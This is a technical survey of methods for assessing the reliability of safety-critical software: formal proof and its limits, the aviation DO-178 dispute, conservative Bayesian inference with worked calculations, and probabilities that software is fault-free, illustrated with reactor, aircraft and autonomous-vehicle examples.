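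Standards such as IEC 61508 recommend stricter development practices for more critical functions. Following these practices is a sensible way to avoid faults, but it doesn't show how reliable the resulting system will be. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what reliability they could claim for a system built with its recommended practices.

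### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Researchers now usually have a computer check each step. A proof needs no operating hours, so the statistical limit on testing doesn't apply to it. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they believed there were no such problems yet.

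Researchers have since proved much larger programs correct. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes two of the best-known examples, the seL4 microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) and the CompCert C compiler. The seL4 proofs extend down to the binary code that the processor runs.

Littlewood and Strigini had two objections to relying on proof, and both still apply. First, a proof can contain a mistake, and an assessor who found it would learn nothing about the program's failure rate, which might be high or extremely low. Second, a proof is about a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real system.

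Verified cryptographic software has recently shown both problems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of these, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), also reported three bugs inside libcrux's verified code, two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof. *Cryspen Series* (Symbolic Software, 2026) adds that the build system accepted false proofs because it did not check proofs by default.

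These reports come from a critic who was looking for faults, so they don't show how common such faults are. The developers' own account is more favourable. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports "several bugs" in HACL* over nine years of use. The library is generated from 245,000 lines of verified code. That is a good record for so much code, but we can't calculate a failure rate from the number of bugs alone.

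Checking proofs more carefully reduces the risk of error, but one must still trust the specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build verification tools and independent checkers confirm the tools' results, because bugs in the tools can let them accept false claims. The paper identifies specifications as the main remaining risk. Reviewers found defects in them, including some in published standards.

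A proof covers only what its theorem states. The theorem in *Pre-QED* (2026) applies only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to the library calls that a test program makes, and it relies on a model of the processor and operating system. Users of the cryptographic code in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) still have to trust the compiler, and the proofs do not rule out leaks of secret data through side channels such as timing. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) assumes that the hardware device does not malfunction, and acknowledges that "no proof about a real-world artifact is ever fully complete".

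Software that meets its specification can still contribute to an accident. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The requirements allowed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight, which delayed the braking. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software applied full nose-down trim after an angle-of-attack sensor failed, as its requirements specified. A proof that the software met its requirements would have succeeded in all three cases. Structural engineers can add a safety margin for unknown conditions by making a part stronger than they calculate it needs to be, but software has no general equivalent.

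To turn a proof into a probability, an assessor would need to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this information. Kobeissi's list doesn't supply it, because it includes problems but not the proofs that held up. Even with such data, a proof would mainly be evidence that the software has no relevant fault, which is a different claim from a low failure rate.

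For some very small programs, testers can try every input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives the example of a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes about 134 million combinations. At his measured speed of 320 tests per second per core, a 32-core computer would finish in under four hours. The result covers every input, provided the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, but it still depends on correct requirements and a reliable way to check each answer.

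### Combining the evidence

A critical system often has several of these kinds of evidence in its favour, and an assessor can combine them using Bayesian statistics. The assessor can base the prior on the developer's record, then update it with test results.

Suppose all ten of a developer's earlier products met a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. The chance that the new product misses it is then 1/12, or 8.3%. The new product now runs for 100,000 hours without failing. If a product that misses the limit would fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the failure-free run lowers the chance of a miss to 3.2%. If the rate would be 10^-7, still a hundred times too high, the chance stays at about 8.3%. Testing can reveal a very bad product but can hardly distinguish a moderately bad one from an adequate one. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that combining a good process with a long failure-free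 run gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

The assumptions behind the evidence also limit the reliability an assessor can claim. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption holds and conservatively treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. An assessor who is 99.9% sure that the specification and test environment are right can then claim a failure probability no lower than about one in a thousand, however good the other evidence is. Additional evidence helps most when it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. If the specification is wrong, a proof based on it can still succeed, and so can millions of tests whose expected answers come from it.

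### The dispute over numbers for software

Civil aviation leaves software failure rates out of certification. Its main guidance, DO-178, published by the standards body RTCA, assigns software a level according to how serious a failure would be, and the level determines the objectives for developing and checking it. The current edition, DO-178C, warns safety assessors not to treat these levels as failure rates. It offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because RTCA had no confidence in the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this approach amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can demonstrate that the software meets the requirement.

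Daniels and Tudor defend the aviation approach by pointing to its results. In 2022, when they wrote, airlines had about 27,000 commercial jets in service, and the DO-178B software guidance had been in use for nearly 30 years. They report that no investigation in that time had found that an aircraft in passenger service was lost because software developed under the guidance implemented its requirements incorrectly. This narrow definition of failure excludes the 737 MAX accidents, because the software did what its requirements specified.

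In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) agree that the service record is extraordinarily impressive, but point out that appealing to thirty years of experience is itself a statistical argument. To complete it, supporters of DO-178 would have to show that most systems achieved 10^-9 and that following the guidance was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next system will achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini expect that the resulting chance of a catastrophic failure during the life of an aircraft type would still be too high, although later testing and operation could reduce it.

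Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Tudor (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, called it "a nonsense" to accept that software has a reliability in the way hardware does. He thought it better to give reasons why the software deserves trust. Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods for this purpose, backed by testing where necessary. They cite a trial on automotive software in which people using three methods each found all 48 planted errors. A formal tool from Tudor's company also found a 49th and was 60–80% faster. The trial is better evidence that formal methods save time than that they produce more reliable software.

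Leaving out the numbers can also misdirect safety work. Ashmore illustrates this with a system that fails if part C fails, or if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail. Part C has a failure probability of 10^-5 and the backup 10^-2. Analysts sometimes enter an implausibly low figure for the software, such as 10^-31, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the software, the chance that it and its backup both fail is 10^-4, assuming independence, which is ten times the risk from C.

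Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that assessors should state openly how little confidence they have. Even people who oppose using probability and want better practices instead need some argument about which practices will lead to fewer accidents. If the evidence justifies only limited confidence in a failure rate below 10^-9, an analysis that shows this has worked properly. Regulators can then refuse the system, accept it despite the doubt, or set a less demanding requirement, at least for its early years. These are social and political decisions about acceptable risk, and an exaggerated technical claim would hide them.

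Designers can also avoid needing ultra-high reliability from any one piece of software. Under 1993 guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) better than 10^-4 for safety-critical software. The main software-based protection system at Sizewell B needed a pfd of only 10^-3 because the reactor also had a separate hard-wired system, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated that the software-based system met this requirement. The complete protection system needed 10^-7. A backup with a pfd of 10^-4 would achieve this, but only if the two systems failed independently. Requirements have since become stricter. By 2011, the protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, had to achieve 10^-9.

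In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever proposing a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software reliability, although many later writers have cited them for one of 10^-4 or 10^-5. They said a single limit for all systems would be "absurd". The claims an assessor can make, and the confidence behind them, depend on the system, the available evidence and how much people know about similar systems.

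At the speed Ashmore measured, one core could run in four hours the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, a failure probability below 10^-6 per demand. Thirty-two cores could run enough tests for 10^-9 in just over five days. Software that has to be tested in real time cannot reach such speeds. Where they are possible, the main doubts are whether the simulated inputs match real use and whether the automatic checker recognises every wrong answer.

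## Conservative Bayesian inference for a single unchanged system

Most critical software cannot run through tests that quickly, so an assessor's conclusion depends heavily on the prior. But to specify a full prior, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible range of failure rates. An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a system's pfd is at most 10^-10, but not know how to distribute the other 10%.

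The missing detail affects how much confidence failure-free operation adds. Suppose two analysts are both 90% sure that the pfd is no higher than 10^-8. One assumes that if it is higher, it is 10^-7, and the other that it is only just above 10^-8. After 10 million demands without a failure, the first analyst is 96% sure that the pfd is no higher than 10^-8, and the second only 91%.

Analysts usually fill such gaps in the prior with a distribution that looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that this may be harmless when there is enough data to outweigh the prior. A record with few or no failures can't outweigh it, so the part the analyst filled in can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic.

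### The procedure

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and reports the worst conclusion they allow. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe it as a sequence of five steps:

1. Choose the quantity to report, such as the expected pfd, the confidence that the pfd is below some bound, or the chance of surviving a number of future demands.
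2. Write down the likelihood of the record. For n independent demands without a failure, it is (1 − q)^n if the pfd is q.
3. Turn the evidence into a few mathematical statements about the prior, such as "the pfd is at most 10^-10 with probability 0.9".
4. Consider every prior that satisfies those statements.
5. Find the prior that gives the least favourable value of the chosen quantity, and report that value.

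Infinitely many priors usually satisfy the statements, but the search for the worst one is manageable because that prior typically puts all its probability on a few points.

### The worst case for the expected pfd

The first CBI result came out of a disagreement about the Sizewell B reactor. Its software-based protection system originally had to have a pfd of 10^-4, and experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that some of the reasoning at one stage was roughly that being reasonably confident of 10^-4 made it acceptable to treat a weaker claim of 10^-3 as true. Bishop and colleagues set out to discover whether such an argument is ever valid.

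Their assessor has a single belief, that the pfd is at most y with confidence 1 − α. The quantity to report is the expected pfd, which is also the assessor's probability that the system will fail on a randomly chosen demand. Before any testing, the worst prior makes both possibilities as bad as they can be. It puts probability 1 − α on a pfd of exactly y and the remaining α on a pfd of 1, a system that always fails. The expected pfd is then

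(1 − α)y + α

The worst-case failure probability can never be less than α, the assessor's doubt. To claim a failure probability of 10^-3, an assessor who believes it is at most 10^-4 must be 99.91% sure of that belief.

A single successful demand rules out a system that always fails, so the worst prior has to change once testing starts. After n failure-free demands it still has two points, with probability 1 − α at y and α at some higher value z. The expected pfd is

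[(1 − α)(1 − y)^n y + α(1 − z)^n z] / [(1 − α)(1 − y)^n + α(1 − z)^n]

Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst-case prior needs only two points. After n failure-free demands, the expected pfd is 1 minus the ratio of the prior probability of surviving n + 1 demands to the prior probability of surviving n. All the belief on one side of y can be moved to a single point, chosen to keep the numerator of this ratio the same. Jensen's inequality implies that the denominator then grows or stays the same, so the expected pfd also rises or stays the same. Doing this on both sides of y leaves two points.

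The lower point belongs at y itself. Moving it up to y raises the pfd of the good case and also makes the clean record slightly weaker evidence for that case, and both changes make the average worse. The upper point is a compromise. If z is very high, the system would almost certainly have failed already, and if z is close to y, it adds little to the average. When α is small, the worst value is about y + 1/n. After 50 clean demands, for example, it is a system that fails about once in 50 demands and has so far been lucky. Putting this value into the formula gives a useful approximation for small α and large n, where e is 2.718:

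worst expected pfd ≈ y + α/((1 − α)en)

The table shows some of the exact values that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a belief that the pfd is at most 0.0005.

| Failure-free demands | Worst expected pfd, 90% prior confidence | Worst expected pfd, 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000537 |
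| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

Fifty failure-free demands are not strong evidence that the pfd is near 0.0005, despite their surprisingly large effect in the last column. With a flat prior, the expected pfd after those demands would be 1/52, or about 0.02. The low figure comes almost entirely from the assessor's 99% belief. The test only had to rule out the very bad systems that made up the worst case for the other 1%.

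### A floor that testing cannot lower

The numbers in both columns approach 0.0005 but never go below it, because the worst expected pfd is a weighted average of y and z, and z is higher than y. After a billion failure-free demands, an assessor who started with this one belief would still have to report an expected pfd of 0.0005, whereas the flat prior would give about one in a billion.

The assessor said that the pfd was probably "at most y", which allows it to be exactly y. The worst prior puts no probability on lower values, so no operating record can raise their probability above zero.

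Bishop and colleagues think this is too conservative. They expect that a real expert would agree that the pfd might be anywhere between zero and y. But that doesn't help unless the expert puts a number on it, because the probability of the lower values could still be arbitrarily small. The expert could also state the probability that the pfd is below some much smaller value, which would lower the floor to that value, but people are very bad at estimating such extreme probabilities. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that the pfd is exactly zero, since a simple design and formal verification can support that belief directly.

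### Confidence in a bound

A regulator may prefer to know how confident an assessor can be that the pfd is no higher than a required bound p. Zhao, Robu and colleagues introduced a version of CBI for this purpose in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor's main belief is that the system meets a stricter engineering goal, ε, with probability θ. Suppose θ is 0.9, ε is 10^-10 and p is 10^-8, so the developers aimed for a pfd a hundred times lower than required.

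The worst prior again has two points. It puts the favourable 90% at exactly 10^-10, the value within the goal that is least likely to produce a failure-free record. It puts the other 10% just above 10^-8, because any probability placed between the two values would support the claim, and testing would be more likely to expose a system much worse than 10^-8.

The rest of the calculation is easiest in odds. Before testing, the odds that the system meets the bound are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. A run of n failure-free demands multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n, which is very nearly e^((p − ε)n). So

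9 × e^((p − ε)n) = 19

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) = 0.747/(9.9 × 10^-9) ≈ 7.55 × 10^7

The assessor needs about 75.5 million failure-free runs. The classical rule, ln(20)/p, requires about 3 × 10^8, or four times as many.

The shorter test is also much weaker evidence on its own. A system with a pfd just above 10^-8 has a 47% chance of completing 75.5 million runs without failure, compared with a 5% chance of passing the classical test. Passing the shorter test only roughly doubles the odds that the pfd is 10^-8 or less, from 9 to 1 under the prior to 19 to 1.

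The next table repeats the calculation for other values of θ, with the same goal and bound.

| Prior confidence θ that the pfd is at most 10^-10 | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence in 10^-8 | Chance that a system just above 10^-8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.19 × 10^8 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.97 × 10^8 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 2.12 × 10^8 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.57 × 10^8 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 7.55 × 10^7 | 47% |
| 0.94 | 1.95 × 10^7 | 82% |
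| 0.95 | 0 | 100% |

An assessor who thinks the system is as likely as not to meet the goal (θ = 0.5) needs almost exactly the classical amount of testing. A sceptic with θ = 0.1 needs considerably more. An assessor with θ = 0.95 needs no testing, because their prior confidence already meets the required level.

The engineering goal ε matters much less, as long as it is well below the bound. Relaxing ε from 10^-10 to 10^-9 raises the requirement only from 75.5 million runs to 83 million. If ε is 9 × 10^-9, just under the bound, the requirement rises to about 750 million. If the bound is stricter than the goal, the worst-case confidence is zero however long the system runs.

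Under the Poisson model, the calculation for failures per hour has the same form. If an assessor is 90% sure that the software achieves 10^-11 failures per hour, the failure-free operation required to support the aviation limit of 10^-9 falls from 3 × 10^9 to 7.55 × 10^8 hours. The fleet of a thousand aircraft would need about 230 years to fly those hours, instead of 900.

### After a failure

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that contain failures. This requires another belief, about the lowest possible pfd. For vehicles they suggest 10^-15 per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect.

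This limit doesn't affect the worst case when the record is clean, but it matters a great deal after one failure. The worst prior then puts the favourable 90% at 10^-15 instead of 10^-10. A failure is extremely unlikely at that value, so the observed failure counts as heavily as possible against the system being good. In the example above, the total needed for 95% confidence rises from 75.5 million runs to about 1.7 billion, more than twenty times as many. Under the classical rule, one failure raises the total only from 300 million to about 470 million.

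If the assessor sets no lowest value, the favourable 90% can all lie at zero. A system that never fails cannot have produced the failure, so the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no further testing can restore it.

### Where θ comes from

One objection is that assessors can choose θ to get the answer they want. Raising θ from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the number of failure-free runs required by about 80 million, and few people could explain why they are 90% sure of something rather than 80%.

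Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as intended. Hardly anyone can determine this fraction directly for a goal of 10^-10, because by the 3/p rule it takes 3 × 10^10 failure-free demands to show that one earlier product met the goal. An assessor who uses the flat-prior formula for a developer's record, (n + 1)/(n + 2), needs eight such products out of eight to reach a θ of 0.9. Testing all eight takes about 2.4 × 10^11 demands, roughly a thousand times as many as the prior then saves.

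In practice, θ has to rest mainly on evidence about the design. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a vehicle with a relatively simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that can stop the vehicle if the machine-learning software makes a mistake. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, notes that CBI could make the required testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high. It adds that the tests must use the same version of the software that the claim is about.

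Turning design evidence into a probability still takes judgement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend questioning experts with formal methods that nuclear risk assessments have used. These methods make the judgement more transparent and less prone to bias, but they don't yield a single correct number. If quite different values are defensible, the assessor should show how the result changes. In the example, 75.5 million clean runs give 95% confidence if θ is 0.9 but only 83% if it is 0.7.

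Defenders of CBI reply that every Bayesian result depends on the prior, and that CBI makes this dependence visible. Readers can see the two numbers that matter, disagree with one of them and redo the calculation. A regulator who accepts only 0.7 for θ can tell the developer to complete 212 million runs. The calculation also works backwards: if a developer can complete only a million runs, θ must already be 0.9495 for the result to reach 0.95, so the test would add practically nothing. This is much harder to see in a full prior, such as a gamma distribution with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2.

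This seems a good answer to the charge of hiding assumptions, but an assessor can still overstate θ. The result is conservative only for the beliefs the assessor has stated. Salako and colleagues warn that different ways of expressing the same evidence can support different claims, and they call it "unethical and dangerous" to pick one because it gives the most favourable result.

### When the worst prior looks absurd

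No engineer would believe that a system's probability of failure on demand must be either exactly 10^-10 or just above 10^-8, but Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor isn't meant to believe it. Someone could hold that view without contradicting the assessor's stated beliefs, and their doubts after seeing the system's record would be justified.

An absurd worst case can also be a useful warning. Salako and colleagues list several possible causes. The assessor may have translated the evidence incorrectly or left out something it supports. The absurd prior may also be the extreme case of a family of reasonable priors, in which case the assessor can't dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome.

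Adding a justified belief can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose that the assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 10^-10, as before, and also has evidence for 93% confidence that it is at most 10^-9. The worst prior can now put only 7% of its probability just above 10^-8, so the required test falls from 75.5 million runs to about 36 million. With enough additional beliefs, only one prior would fit them all, and CBI would become ordinary Bayesian inference.

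### Each question has its own worst case

A prior that is cautious for one quantity may be optimistic for another, and Zhao and colleagues consider it an easy mistake to reuse one. In the running example, after 10 million clean demands, the worst prior for the expected pfd puts the doubtful 10% at about 10^-7. An analyst who reused this prior to calculate confidence in the 10^-8 bound would get 96% and stop testing, although the worst case is 91%. Conversely, the worst prior for the bound gives an expected pfd of 1.0 × 10^-9, a quarter of the worst-case value.

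Statisticians had studied sets of priors long before CBI. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates CBI to robust Bayesian analysis, which examines how sensitive a result is to changes in the prior and other inputs. A robust analysis normally reports both ends of the range of results, whereas an assessor using CBI checks only whether the worse end is acceptable. In the example, the confidence in 10^-8 lies between 90% and 100% before testing, and between 95% and 100% after 75.5 million clean runs. The top of the range stays at 100% because the remaining 10% of the prior probability could all lie between the goal and the bound. If the range is narrow, the missing details of the prior hardly matter.

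### Predicting future failure-free operation

Littlewood and Wright preferred to use the probability that the next m demands will all succeed, which requires a different worst-case prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found that prior for any number of past successes and failures.

An assessor divides the possible pfd values into intervals and gives each interval a probability. Salako and Muhammad prove that any prior with those probabilities gives the same prediction as some prior with one point in each interval, so finding the worst prior only requires choosing one point per interval. When there have been no failures, the worst prior depends on a single critical value. It places each interval's probability at the upper end if the interval is below the critical value, at the lower end if it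 is above, and at the critical value itself if the interval contains it.

Salako and Muhammad applied this to the reactor test from Littlewood and Wright's work, in which a flat prior and 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. They kept only three probabilities from the flat prior: 0.000001 that the pfd is below 10^-6, 0.9999 that it is above 10^-4, and the small remainder that it is in between. With these beliefs alone, the same prediction needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

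The difference comes entirely from how the prior spreads probability within each interval. The flat prior spreads its 0.9999 evenly between 10^-4 and 1, so most of it goes to systems so unreliable that they would fail within a few demands. The worst prior puts all of it at about 2.4 × 10^-4, where a system would have about a one in three chance of passing the original test. Moving the upper boundary from 10^-4 to 10^-5 changes the required total only to about 40,000. The flat prior therefore reduces the required testing by nine-tenths because it assumes an even spread, which few assessors would think to defend.

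The CBI total rises to 52,320 demands after one failure and 75,760 after two, between five and six times the flat-prior totals. If the assessor has stated probabilities for only two intervals, a single failure permanently reduces the worst-case prediction to zero. Salako and Muhammad think this should not be dismissed as excessive caution, because the assessor's beliefs allow for that worst case.

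These results apply to software that acts on demand and are derived assuming that demands are independent, although related work found that even small correlations can matter a lot.

The floor also limits these predictions. If the lowest interval ends at y, the worst-case chance of surviving m more demands cannot exceed (1 − y)^m. With y = 10^-6, the worst-case chance of another million successes is at most 37%, however long the system has run without failure. The limit disappears only if the assessor gives some probability to a pfd of exactly zero.

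## The chance that software contains no faults at all

An assessor who gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero believes that the software may have no fault that could cause the failure in question. Researchers call this property fault-freeness or "perfection", and π denotes the probability that the software has it.

A program counts as "perfect" if it has no faults that can cause the failure at issue, though it may have many other bugs. A program that meets its written requirements can still have such a fault if the requirements are wrong, as they were in the two 737 MAX accidents.

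Fault-free software never fails in the relevant way, however long people use it. The chance of surviving any period without such a failure is therefore at least π, the probability that the software is fault-free. If an assessor knows only that the failure rate is low, the chance of survival falls toward zero as the period gets longer.

### A lower limit on lifetime survival

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, used this difference to connect two camps of assessors. One camp wanted statistical evidence from realistic testing, and the other wanted convincing signs that the program had no defects. Both kinds of evidence affect the chance of surviving T uses:

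P(no failure in T uses) = π + (1 − π) × P(a faulty program survives T uses)

The second term can't be negative, so the total is at least π. How much this lower bound helps depends on how heavily people will use the system. The table shows three of Bertolino and Strigini's examples. Each gives the chance that software will run for its whole lifetime without failing if it certainly has faults and its failure probability per use is known.

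| System | Uses in its lifetime | Survival at 10^-3 per use | Survival at 10^-7 per use | Survival at 10^-9 per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 0.94 | 0.999994 | almost 1 |
| Airliner type, 400 aircraft, 300 flights a year each for 30 years | 3.6 million | almost 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 |
| Car model, a million cars, 300 trips a year each for 10 years | 3 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.05 |

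If π is 0.9, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 0.90 in every row. For the reactor, that is slightly worse than the chance given by a failure probability of 10^-3, which testers can demonstrate. For the car, it is far better than the chance given by 10^-9. To get a 90% chance of a failure-free lifetime from the failure rate alone, the car maker would need a failure probability below 3.5 × 10^-11 per trip. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 85 billion failure-free trips, or 28 times as many as all the cars will ever make.

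A claim of fault-freeness also depends less on the operational profile than a claim about failure rate does. Fault-free software stays fault-free in any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) think this would be useful in the car industry, where suppliers develop some safety components without knowing which vehicle will use them.

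However, π does not measure how unreliable the software will be if it does have a fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and Bertolino and Strigini point out that a single realistic test would have revealed it. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of avionics software with a 90% chance of being fault-free and a 10% chance of failing on one flight in a hundred. This software has at least a 90% chance of never causing a catastrophe, but few people would accept it. Regulators will therefore want some evidence from operation as well.

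### Adding a failure-free record

Suppose that the software has run for t0 hours without failing. If it has a fault, let λ be its failure rate. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

(π + (1 − π)e^(−λ(t0 + t))) / (π + (1 − π)e^(−λt0))

The denominator is the prior probability of surviving the first t0 hours, and the numerator is the prior probability of surviving both periods. The assessor doesn't know λ, and in 1998 there was no good way to deal with this. Strigini and Povyakalo solved the problem by using the value of λ that makes the prediction worst. They worked with demands, but the calculation for hours is the same.

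A single value of λ is enough, because replacing a range of possible rates with the one rate that gives the same chance of surviving t0 hours never makes the prediction more optimistic. The worst rate is neither very low nor very high, as with the worst case for the expected pfd.

If π = 0.9 and the future period is as long as the past one, the formula becomes (0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x), where x = e^(−λt0). It is lowest when x² + 18x − 9 = 0, which gives x = 0.487 and a survival chance of 0.974. This worst case is a program that fails on average once every 1.4 × t0 hours and had a 49% chance of running for the past period without failing. If the future period is ten times as long as the past one, the worst case is a program that fails about once every 4 × t0 hours, and the chance of survival is 0.927.

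| Future period, as a multiple of t0 | Worst case, π = 0.5 | Worst case, π = 0.9 | Worst case, π = 0.99 | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.9996 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.974 | 0.997 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.927 | 0.993 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.516 | 0.905 | 0.991 | 0.010 |

As the future period grows longer, the worst-case probability of failure-free operation approaches π, while the probability from the flat prior approaches zero. The expected failure rate is also lower. With π = 0.9, it is at worst about 0.04/t0, compared with 1/t0 from the flat prior. The fleet of a thousand aircraft would need about 12 failure-free years, instead of 300, to bring the expected rate down to 10^-9 per hour.

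An evenly spread prior is as misleading here as it was in the reactor example. If an assessor assumes that faulty software is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1, then with π = 0.9 and 1,000 failure-free demands, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands is about 1 in 18,000. With the same π but a different prior for faulty software, that chance could be as high as 1 in 38.

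A failure-free record doesn't necessarily make it more likely that the software has no faults. The software may have a fault that causes failures too rarely for the record to reveal it, so the worst-case value of π stays at 0.9 however long the record gets. This would change if engineers could show that any fault must cause failures at some minimum rate. If every possible fault caused at least one failure in 10,000 demands, then 50,000 failure-free demands would raise π from 0.9 to more than 0.999. Strigini and Povyakalo think engineers usually cannot demonstrate such a minimum. It might have to be very low, since the IBM faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years.

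A single relevant failure reduces π to zero and makes the worst-case prediction useless. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it resembles how engineers react when a product reputed to have no design faults fails. They stop using the original argument, and they take the product out of service and repair it, show that something other than a design fault caused the failure, or show that the fault is rare enough to accept.

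### Evidence that a program is fault-free

For most software, π is close to zero. Bertolino and Strigini thought that large telephone switching programs and popular word processors had a negligible chance of being free of defects. They considered a π above 0.9 plausible for an extremely simple and very thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single yes or no. They also thought it plausible when the claim covers only a few well-understood kinds of failure that a proof or rigorous check has ruled out.

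Safety standards mostly recommend ways to avoid faults, remove them or prove that they are absent. Littlewood and Strigini argue that following these practices is evidence that the software has no faults, and not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. This seems right, because a reviewer who checks a program line by line learns something about whether it has faults, but very little about how often an overlooked fault would cause a failure.

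Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to estimate π. An assessor can look at how many similar products from the same developer were fault-free, or estimate how many faults the program had before verification and what share of them verification usually catches. If similar programs have an average of two dangerous faults before verification, and verification catches 95% of them, an average of 0.1 remain. If the number of remaining faults follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that there are none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A larger program that starts with 100 dangerous faults would have an average of five left, and its π would be about 0.7%.

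Developers can rarely claim that a large machine-learning system is fault-free. If they build a neural network to recognise pedestrians, they usually know from their own tests that it sometimes misses one. Nobody can specify the right answer for every possible image, so there is also no complete specification to prove the network against. The vehicle's simple safety subsystem is a better candidate for a high π.

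Even for simple programs, the evidence from earlier products is ambiguous, because a product that ran for decades without failing may have been fault-free or may have had a fault too rare to appear. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest a weaker claim, "quasi-fault-freeness", in which the assessor is confident only that the failure probability is extremely small. The rest of the calculation works as before. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, call a backup channel of this kind "quasi-perfect".

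Whether the weaker claim is good enough depends on how long the system will be in use. The fleet of a thousand aircraft flies 10^8 hours in its lifetime. If the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10^-10 per hour, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 0.9 × e^(−0.01), or 0.89, which is close to the 0.9 guaranteed by the same confidence in fault-freeness. If the assessor can be 90% sure only that the rate is at most 10^-8, the guaranteed chance falls to 0.33.

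### A complex channel with a simple backup

Many critical systems are too complex for anyone to claim credibly that they have no faults, but designers can add a simple backup. For example, the main protection system at Sizewell B had about 100,000 lines of code, while its hard-wired backup did much less and needed no software.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what an assessor can claim for such a pair. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one relevant fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the very pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

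P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

Multiplying the two failure probabilities would be a mistake, as the N-version experiments showed. In the earlier example, where one input in a thousand is hard, if B fails, the input must be a hard one, so A's chance of failing on it rises from 0.01% to 10%.

Whether B is imperfect, by contrast, doesn't depend on which demand comes next. An assessor who learns that B has a fault somewhere learns nothing about whether the next demand is hard. A's chance of failing on it is still 10^-4, so the assessor can multiply pA by pB.

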